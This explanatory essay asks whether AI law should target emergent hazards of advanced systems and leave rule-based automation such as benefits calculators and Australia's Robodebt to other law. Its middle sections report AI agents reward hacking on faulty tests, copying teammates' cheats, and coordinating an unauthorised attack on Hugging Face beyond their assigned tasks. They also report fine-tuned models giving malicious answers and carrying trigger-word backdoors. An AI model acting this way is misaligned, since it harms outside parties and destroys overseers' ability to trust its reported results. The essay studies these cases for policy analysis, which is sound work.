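# Focusing AI regulation on the emergent hazards of advanced systems rather than on rule-based automation

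## What would it mean to regulate emergent hazards and leave rule-based automation out?

Any law on artificial intelligence (AI) must define which software it covers. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, and a growing number of US state laws set different boundaries, and researchers also disagree about where the boundary belongs. One proposal would focus AI law on unforeseen hazards from the most advanced systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Software that only applies rules written by people would remain under existing law in areas such as benefits, credit and employment.

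### A benefits calculator and an AI agent

Universal Credit is a British welfare payment for people on low incomes or out of work. The government's guidance page, *Universal Credit*, gives the rule for people with wages: the payment goes down by 55p for every £1 they earn. Claimants who have a child, or whose disability or health condition affects their ability to work, may first earn a "work allowance". It is £427 a month for those who get help with housing costs and £710 for most others. A benefits calculator turns this into one line of arithmetic:

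reduction = 0.55 × (monthly wages − work allowance), and never less than zero

A mother who earns £1,000 a month and gets help with her rent therefore loses 0.55 × (1,000 − 427), or £315.15. Somebody typed the 55p into the program, where it can be changed. If the answer is wrong, an auditor can compare the code with the regulations line by line and find the fault. The rule can still have awkward results. For instance, a claimant's payment changes if her employer pays her twice in one monthly assessment period. Perhaps nobody wanted that, but a careful reader of the rule could have predicted it.

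Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a fault in its software. The agent is built around a general-purpose model, a program that can do many kinds of task without a programmer having written the instructions for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build such an agent. They collect a huge number of examples from the internet. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, they run the examples through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. Post-training adjusts the weights further, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Finally, programmers add "scaffolding",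 ordinary code that connects the model to tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface. The user states a goal in plain language. The model generates a step, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result to the model as input, and the cycle repeats.

An engineer can print out every weight in such a model, but nothing in the printout corresponds to the 55p, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites research at the AI company Anthropic showing that, even in fairly simple cases, accurately describing a model's mechanism takes an overwhelmingly large causal diagram. Developers therefore learn what a model does largely by running it, but tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, according to the *International AI Safety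 Report 2026*.

A lot of software falls between these two examples. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes code-driven from data-driven AI but warns against treating the distinction as strict, since one system can combine both. The agent is one such system, because its model learned from data and people wrote its scaffolding.

### Systems, hazards and risks

A *rule-based system* is software that follows decision rules people wrote rather than derived from data, like the calculator. A *learning system* is software that a training procedure has fitted to data or feedback. This second category is very wide and includes credit-scoring models, which have been in use for decades according to *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), a submission from the Australian research nonprofit Gradient Institute.

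An *advanced system* is one of the most capable general-purpose learning systems of its time, including agents built on it. Many writers use "frontier AI" to mean much the same thing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats only general-purpose models at or near the state of the art as frontier models. Because the state of the art moves, a system can stop being advanced without changing. The credit-scoring model is neither rule-based nor advanced, so a proposal to focus on advanced systems and leave out rule-based ones does not settle how to treat it.

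A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, and a *risk* is that harm weighed by its likelihood and severity. Pressurized gas in a tank is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on the valves, the alarms and how many people work nearby. An *emergent hazard* is one that nobody designed or specified. It appears as developers enlarge or train a system, as many people use it, or as it interacts with other systems.

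A *societal hazard* is a hazard to many people or to shared institutions, which no single user's complaint would fully reveal. Smuha gives the example of a biased facial recognition system, which harms the people it misidentifies and the group they belong to, but also harms everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Individual complaints are a poor way to detect such harm, Smuha explains, because people often do not know that an opaque system has affected them. Those who do know may have lost too little to justify a challenge, or may have consented in return for some personal benefit. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, adds that many individually lawful design decisions can together shape what a population reads and how it behaves, with no single violation for an authority to pursue.

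Some hazards are both emergent and societal, but others are only one of the two. Smuha's example of political manipulation through psychological profiling is societal because it threatens elections, but it isn't emergent because somebody plans it. When an agent unexpectedly deletes one customer's files, the hazard is emergent but harms only that customer. The term "systemic risk" is also confusing because it has more than one meaning. In the AI Act it means a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most capable general-purpose models, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy.

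### Four uses of the word "emergent"

Writers on AI use "emergent" and "emerging" to mean at least four different things, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

The best-known use of "emergent" concerns **unforeseen abilities**. In a 2022 paper on large language models (models trained on text), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition: a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute how abrupt such jumps are. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a much looser usage, which covers every capability that develops implicitly during pre-training.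 By that definition, nearly everything a language model can do is emergent, and most of it is harmless.

**Unforeseen behaviour** concerns a system's tendencies rather than its abilities. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained a language model to write insecure computer code, and the model then showed a broad range of worrying behaviours unrelated to coding. Such a change need not involve any new skill, so a test of abilities alone could miss it.

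A third use covers **effects of interaction**. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also discusses "emergent agency", where a group shows aims or capacities that its members lack. Of the four uses, this is the closest to what complexity scientists mean by emergence. Krakauer and colleagues explain that a property is emergent when it allows a simpler description of the whole. A flock of birds, for example, avoids obstacles together while each bird only keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close. The property need not be surprising or sudden. Krakauer and colleagues think that much of what AI researchers call emergence is better described as learning, and they point out that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because such systems arise by design. Regulators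 don't need to settle which term is right, since a hazard that nobody specified needs attention under either name. The flock is a bigger problem for the proposal, because its behaviour comes from simple rules, which suggests that interaction might create emergent hazards among rule-based systems too.

Finally, risk management specialists use "emerging risks" to mean **newly noticed risks**. The International Risk Governance Council's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2018) include familiar risks that appear in unfamiliar conditions, such as malaria reaching new altitudes as temperatures rise. The European Food Safety Authority's page *Emerging risks and horizon scanning* likewise counts unexpected new exposure to a known hazard. "Emerging" in this sense describes what people know about a risk, and the Council expects emerging risks to become familiar ones as information accumulates.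 An old rule-based program can carry an emerging risk if an agency starts applying it to a new group of people.

The definition of an emergent hazard covers unforeseen abilities that can do harm, unforeseen behaviour, and effects of interaction, but not risks that are merely newly noticed.

### What a scope clause does

To regulate emergent hazards and leave rule-based automation out, a legislature needs a *scope clause*, the part of a law that sets which systems, people or activities it covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into what the law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and when. The dispute here is mostly about what the law should regulate.

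A scope clause is *over-inclusive* when it covers cases that the law does not need to cover to achieve its purpose, and *under-inclusive* when it misses cases that the law does need to cover. Schuett links over-inclusiveness to the EU principle of proportionality, under which EU action may not go further than its objectives require, and under-inclusiveness to a loss of effectiveness. One definition can have both faults. If a law defines AI as software that achieves goals in the world, it covers harmless game-playing programs but arguably excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals.

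Whether a law is over-inclusive or under-inclusive depends on its purpose. A law meant to prevent harm from software whose behavior nobody can predict is over-inclusive if it covers a rule-based benefits calculator, but a law meant to stop wrongful benefit cuts is under-inclusive if it leaves the calculator out. Some disagreements over scope are therefore disagreements about what AI law is for.

Drafting can also go wrong when people agree on the purpose. In 2017, New York City set up a task force to examine its use of automated decision systems (O'Shaughnessy, 2022, *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*). One agency objected that the proposed definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems should be subject to oversight. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives a general name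 to rules that rely unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics. Legislators can hardly avoid proxies here, because a company could not tell whether a statute covering "systems that will surprise us" applied to it.

### The proposal as three claims

At its strongest the proposal consists of three claims, which different kinds of evidence can test.

1. **Advanced systems create hazards of a distinct kind.** Gradient Institute argues that the capabilities of these systems change at an unpredictable pace, that people put them to uses nobody anticipated, and that even their developers understand little of how they work inside. A regulator who assesses one use at a time cannot assess uses that nobody has thought of, and cannot obtain from the developer an explanation that the developer does not have. In a white paper of March 2023 the UK government reasoned in a similar way from two characteristics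 of AI, "adaptivity" and "autonomy", which together can make outputs hard to explain, predict or control. The claim would fail if the supposedly new hazards turned out to be ordinary software faults, or if simple systems produced the same kind of hazard.

2. **Law can pick those systems out.** The test must be one that a company can apply beforehand and a court can apply afterwards. The AI Act, for example, separates AI from other software by its capacity for "inference", meaning that it derives from its inputs how to produce its outputs. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, offer the proposal mixed support. They find that a single regulatory target no longer suits both task-specific and general-purpose AI, but also that generality and adaptability make general-purpose AI a poor target.

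3. **Simple automation is better left to other law.** This does not require simple automation to be harmless. The argument is that people can read a written rule and compare it with the statute it is meant to apply, and that laws on discrimination, data protection and fair administration already bind whoever uses the software. The claim is a comparison, so it depends on how well those other laws work in practice. Critics cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used crude income averaging to demand money from welfare recipients who often did not owe it.

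Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Someone who accepts the first two and rejects the third will want special rules for advanced systems as well as rules for rule-based tools such as calculators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, supports a combination of this sort, in which tailored rules for frontier AI complement rules on particular uses. If only the second claim is wrong, the hazards remain and lawmakers need to base their rules on something else, perhaps the company or the activity.

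Gradient Institute's position is more cautious than the full proposal. It accepts that standard regulatory principles could suit some kinds of AI. For advanced AI, it asks for a national body to research and monitor capabilities and risks before any broad mandatory rules are introduced. Its separate *Policy submission on the regulation of AI and automated decision making* advises that regulation should not, in general, target the technology itself. Gradient Institute's work therefore supports the first claim much more directly than the second.

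Four other positions compete with the proposal:

- **Cover all automated decisions.** O'Shaughnessy would start from a broad scope that includes classical algorithms, and narrow it only to make enforcement feasible or to target harms unique to particular complex algorithms.
- **Regulate uses.** The UK government's white paper would fit the rules to the likely outcomes of each application, so that a clothing retailer's chatbot faces different treatment from a similar one in medical diagnosis.
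- **Stay technology-neutral.** Australia's Productivity Commission, in draft recommendations of August 2025 that Gradient Institute reprints, would write rules about effects and functions wherever possible and keep AI-specific regulation as a last resort.
- **Set thresholds for the most capable models.** Supporters of this approach would attach duties to models above a certain level of capability or of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training them, and would leave the treatment of simpler software as a separate question.

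## Do advanced systems create hazards that nobody programmed?

The proposal's first claim is that advanced systems can cause harm that can't be traced to any line of code. By contrast, when the benefits calculator wrongly cuts someone's payment, an auditor can find the line responsible. Researchers have looked for such untraceable hazards in single models, in groups of agents that work together, and in societies where many people use AI. The evidence is strong for single models and groups, at least in the laboratory, but much weaker for societies.

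### Abilities that appear with scale

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its average error, called the loss, falls smoothly as developers add training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) showed that performance on particular tasks can instead rise abruptly. It lists dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and models above a certain size did much better. OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, needed about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training before it could add and subtract two- and three-digit numbers, and Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³.

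One of these cases surprised specialists. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google later scored well above chance with PaLM, which used about eight times as much compute and none of the major design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. If dangerous abilities emerge in the same way, regulators can learn little about future models by testing current ones.

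Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers mark the tests. Suppose a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the researcher gives credit only for a wholly correct answer, the score is

whole-task success = p × p × … × p (L times) = p^L

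If the researcher counts the correct steps instead, the average score is L × p, which rises in a straight line as p rises. For a task of ten steps the two scores look like this:

| Chance of getting each step right | Correct steps out of ten, on average | Chance of getting the whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

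Raising per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 adds an average of only 1.5 correct steps to a ten-step task, but it makes success on the whole task more than five times as likely. A smooth fall in the loss can produce the same jump. If each step is one token, the chance of getting a step right is p = e^(−loss), and the chance of getting all L steps right is e^(−L × loss). When the loss falls from 0.223 to 0.051, the success rate on a ten-token task rises from 11% to 60%.

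Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation by scoring the same answers from GPT-3 and its successors to multiplication and addition problems in two ways. Performance jumped with model size when they required every digit to be right, but improved steadily when they counted wrong tokens. When they set many more problems, the small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed cases of emergence. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in it appeared under two metrics that give no credit for a near miss. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer said that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new capabilities.

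That was premature. Wei and his co-authors had already noticed that all-or-nothing marking can hide gradual progress. They found that the loss on six of their tasks improved even in models that scored no better than chance, but they could not use it to predict the size at which a model would start to succeed. Later researchers also found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answers on two multiple-choice exams. This measure gives credit for partial progress, yet it only began to improve once a model's pre-training loss had dropped below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained from different random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start a training run. On an addition task the models fell into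 two clusters, even under a continuous measure, so luck can help decide whether a model acquires an ability. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Does the metric matter to a regulator?

An attacker who needs ten steps to break into a computer network gains nothing by completing only eight. A regulator worried about such an attack is therefore right to measure success on the whole task. That success rate rises from 11% to 60%, which makes the network less safe even if the jump is called an artefact of the metric.

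Under the mirage argument, regulators may still get some warning, because the success rate on single steps may rise predictably long before the whole task becomes feasible. But small errors in that rate produce large errors in the forecast. If the single-step rate is estimated at 95% but could be anywhere from 93% to 97%, the success rate on a ten-step task could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. The steps of a real task also depend on one another, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independence is only an approximation.

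Low scores can mislead too. A model with a 0.1% chance of completing a task will probably fail every time in a test of 100 attempts, and the tester will record that it lacks the ability. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable tool. If each independent attempt has an 11% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

A more basic difficulty is that developers cannot predict performance on a task nobody has thought of. Wei and colleagues point out that developers do not explicitly train a model for most of the tasks it can do from a prompt, and that the full range of those tasks is probably unknown. This unpredictability remains even if every ability improves smoothly. It is also more relevant to the proposal, since an emergent hazard does not have to appear suddenly. The record of abrupt jumps is therefore fairly weak evidence for the first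 claim, and what models do without being asked is better evidence.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Companies often adapt a finished model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In the experiments on "emergent misalignment", Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

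The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones that its developers had not intended, to about 20% of a selected set of questions. The original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AI should enslave humans. When a user told one fine-tuned model that she was fed up with her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

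Control experiments showed that insecure code alone was not enough to produce the effect. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a class on security. Betley and his co-authors suggest that the model picks up on the apparent malice of an assistant that secretly sabotages its user, and that the training strengthens malice in general. Later studies that they review support this idea. One found a feature inside a model, which its discoverers called a "toxic persona", that became stronger during training on insecure code and then became active on unrelated questions.

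Other researchers produced the same effect without insecure code. They used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, and obtained misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Betley and his co-authors also used number sequences written by a model under instructions to be evil, and left those instructions out of the training data. A person who read the sequences might have noticed how often 666 appeared. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment that removed that clue. The researchers took number sequences from a misaligned model, deleted every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. An auditor who checked that training data line by line, as one would check the calculator, would have found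 only harmless-looking numbers.

Later studies have also found the effect. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code made answers less aligned in all four model families tested, including Qwen3.5, an openly available model with 397 billion weights. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that the misbehaviour is broad but varies a good deal from one question to the next. A developer could therefore miss it by asking the wrong questions. Betley and his co-authors also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger word, which an ordinary test would not include.

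This is good evidence that a model can develop harmful tendencies that nobody specified, and the result surprised researchers who study such models. It is weaker evidence of harm in the world, because the experimenters chose the bad training data on purpose and another language model judged the answers. Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict whether a model would cause harm in practice. In one of the studies they cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, and a little further training on harmless examples reduced it considerably.

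The results also make it harder to separate advanced systems from other learning systems. Misaligned answers generally become more common as models get bigger, but researchers have produced them in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, far smaller than the most advanced models.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of them on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and each was supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The fullest outside account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

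Many of the agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat and came across signs of one another in an internal service they shared. One of them set up a message board there, and over the next few days about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. They expected the program to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never built that check.

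Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. One of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Two ordinary engineering faults contributed to the attack: OpenAI had not properly separated the agents, and the benchmark contained broken tasks. Fixing either might have prevented the attack, but these faults only created an opportunity. A rule-based program with an impossible task and the same access would have stopped or returned an error, because nobody had programmed it to attack another company. Nobody had instructed the agents to do so either, yet their reasoning, which METR read, shows that they joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

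The group also did things that its members could not have done separately. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of the work on. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own scores to get information for the rest. This comes close to the "emergent agency" that researchers on multi-agent risk had described in 2025. It happened in a working company's systems, whereas earlier evidence had come mostly from simulations and laboratory tests.

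It is harder to say how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have gathered agents that were misbehaving anyway. METR's investigation was also limited. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could redact the report, and they relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse much of the material. To separate influence from selection, researchers would need to choose at random which agents see the cheating.

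### Experiments on how cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

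In most of the experiments the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. How often they cheated depended heavily on what they could see:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A team record with nothing in it yet | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A team record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

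The 33% figure looks odd because an empty record contains no bad example. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without it. Someone who writes such a sentence is describing how the software works and probably doesn't expect it to lead agents to break an explicit rule.

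The contrast between 94% and 4% overstates the effect of a bad example, because agents in those teams were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. A problem that was easy for one agent to cheat on was probably easy for its teammates too. Vaid's later experiments isolate the effect better because he controlled what the record contained, and the effect was still very large. When he added one accepted cheat to a record that had none, cheating rose from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra.

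Two explanations fit the results, and both are probably right. First, agents may take an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. They copied the same code far more often when it was marked as accepted in the record than when it was marked as rejected or had no verdict, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Second, the cheat shows working code to agents whose honest solutions have failed, which would explain why so many copied a cheat even after the reviewer had rejected it.

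Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that always cheated. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, but not whether that work had been accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the record didn't show whether it had.

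The habit did not last long. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

These experiments establish cause and effect, which the Hugging Face incident cannot, but only in a narrow setting. Every task was a programming problem with no honest way to pass, so the rates are surely higher than they would be in ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but a case at Google DeepMind suggests that agents can introduce one themselves. As The Next Web reported in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent working on mathematical proofs found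 a flaw in the program that checked them. The platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

Behavior also varies greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The developer alone does not seem to explain this result, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

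For regulators, the most important comparison is between the agent alone and the agent in a team, with the same weights and the same rule against cheating. Someone who tested gpt-5.6-luna by itself would have measured 7% and might well have approved it. The hazard came from the way the agents were connected, which a company using the model can change at any time. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic expects dealings between agents to grow rapidly and says it is very uncertain what they will look like at scale.

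Rule-based systems can also produce surprises when they interact, and automated trading worsened the "flash crash" of US share prices in 2010. But trading programs can do damage together while each follows its own fixed rules, whereas Vaid's agents broke a rule after seeing a teammate get away with breaking it.

### Effects on whole societies

Some possible hazards do not require any system to misbehave. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions through a long series of small, individually sensible steps. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, buy things and complain, but also because these institutions cannot run without people. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and an army needs soldiers who are willing to obey.

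As AI takes over more of this work, Kulveit and his co-authors expect the second kind of influence to weaken. A firm that replaces its staff with AI becomes more competitive, and its rivals have to follow. A state that gets most of its revenue from automated industry needs less popular support. Losing influence in one area then makes losing it in another more likely, because those with economic power can shape politics and culture. People might eventually be unable to reverse the process, even though no machine had seized power and no company had broken the law.

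This hazard would be both emergent and societal, but the case for it is an argument about the future. It depends heavily on how much institutions serve people because they need people, rather than because people hold legal power over them. If votes, property rights and courts are enough by themselves, people could stop working and remain in charge. Many states that live on oil revenue treat their citizens badly, which is a discouraging precedent, but Norway shows that a country with strong institutions can avoid this. The argument can't be tested properly until AI replaces far more human work than it has so far, and by then it might be late to act.

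AI companions are already in wide use, but the data on them are hard to interpret. One in five Americans have interacted with AI designed to simulate a romantic partner, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Stanford researchers analysed the conversations of over 1,000 users of Character.AI, a companion service. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reported poor well-being among users with small social networks. But people with few friends may have poor well-being whatever software they use.

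The companions may make people lonelier, or lonely people may be more likely to use them. The second explanation alone could produce a large difference between users and non-users. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 300 are lonely and companions have no effect on loneliness. If half of the lonely people and 26% of the others use a companion, there will be 332 users, of whom 45% are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. A survey would show that users are twice as likely to be lonely, even though banning companions would not reduce loneliness.

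Studies that follow the same people over time can show whether companion use or loneliness tends to come first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. It also tracked major life events, according to The Star, which concluded that chatbots do not relieve loneliness. Tracking these events allows a study to account for a bereavement or a move to a new town, but not for every other difference between people who turn to a chatbot and people who don't.

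Studies have not yet settled whether companion chatbots increase loneliness. If they do, the effect closely fits the definition of a societal hazard, because no user could tell from her own case whether the chatbot had made her lonelier, so she would have nothing definite to complain about.

### The 2023 case for special rules

The claim that advanced models need their own rules predates most of this evidence. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued for such rules in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with contributors from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples of such abilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control.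 They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report on the development of such models, and enforcement, possibly including licences.

The argument has three premises. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected. A developer cannot reliably prevent a model in wide use from causing harm. Models can spread quickly to people who will ignore the safeguards.

Later evidence supports the first premise, though in a different form. The paper focuses on what a model can do, and the dispute over metrics suggests that forecasts of those abilities might improve. The clearest surprises since then have been in what models tend to do and how they behave in groups. A regulator who tested only for dangerous abilities would miss an agent that could always have cheated but starts to do so when it joins a team. The standards that Anderljung and his co-authors propose would partly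 address this, since they include tests of whether people can control a model as well as tests of its abilities.

The second premise has turned out to be too narrow. It is about models in wide use, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in their developer's own test, and one of the models was internal to OpenAI. A law that applied only after release would have come too late. The white paper called for government intervention both during and after development, and the case for intervening during development now looks stronger than it did in 2023.

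The evidence here for the third premise is weaker. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that anyone with a copy of an openly released model can retrain it and, on purpose or by accident, undo the developer's work on its behaviour. But they did not measure how quickly the most dangerous abilities spread from the leading companies to everyone else.

None of this evidence shows that frontier models produce a kind of hazard that other learning systems cannot. Vaid found that two open models with only about 8 billion weights also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and emergent misalignment has appeared in even smaller models. Capability mainly affects how much damage follows. A weak agent that copies a cheat spoils a programming exercise, while several hundred advanced agents attacked a company. The best argument for separate frontier rules is therefore that frontier models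 pose a greater risk because the harm they cause can be more severe.

Anderljung and colleagues also deliberately left some dangerous systems out of their frontier rules. They would use more targeted law for a narrow model built to find toxic molecules, because its builder intends, or can at least foresee, the terrible harm it could do. The proposal relies on the same distinction between foreseen and unforeseen hazards. But they also wanted governments to address the risks of existing AI urgently, with the frontier rules as an addition.

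## How much harm does rule-based automation do?

The proposal would leave simple automation to laws other than AI regulation. Courts and official inquiries have documented several disasters that ordinary software caused while such laws were in force. These notorious cases show how bad the harm can get and how long the law can take to stop it, but not how often such software fails, since most benefits calculators presumably work.

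### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated search, known as Robodebt, for welfare recipients who had under-reported their wages. Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly, and demanded money if they didn't.

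Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, earning nothing. She reports all of this correctly. Her income for the year is A$26,000, and the software calculates

assumed income = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

She now appears to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight she was on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns (a simpler taper than the real one), the department will claim that it overpaid her by 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

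Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same wage all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that a steady wage is unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. Many people on benefits are in this position. The scheme also reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a recipient might need payslips from a job she had left long before.

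The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking it from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, cites the Royal Commission for a higher count of 526,000 people and 794,000 debts. The court also noted many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt, and the new settlement covers people who became mentally ill after losing someone close to them in this way.

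In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission, in passages that the court quotes, found that the proposal put to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. In April of that year, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued for another two and a half years.

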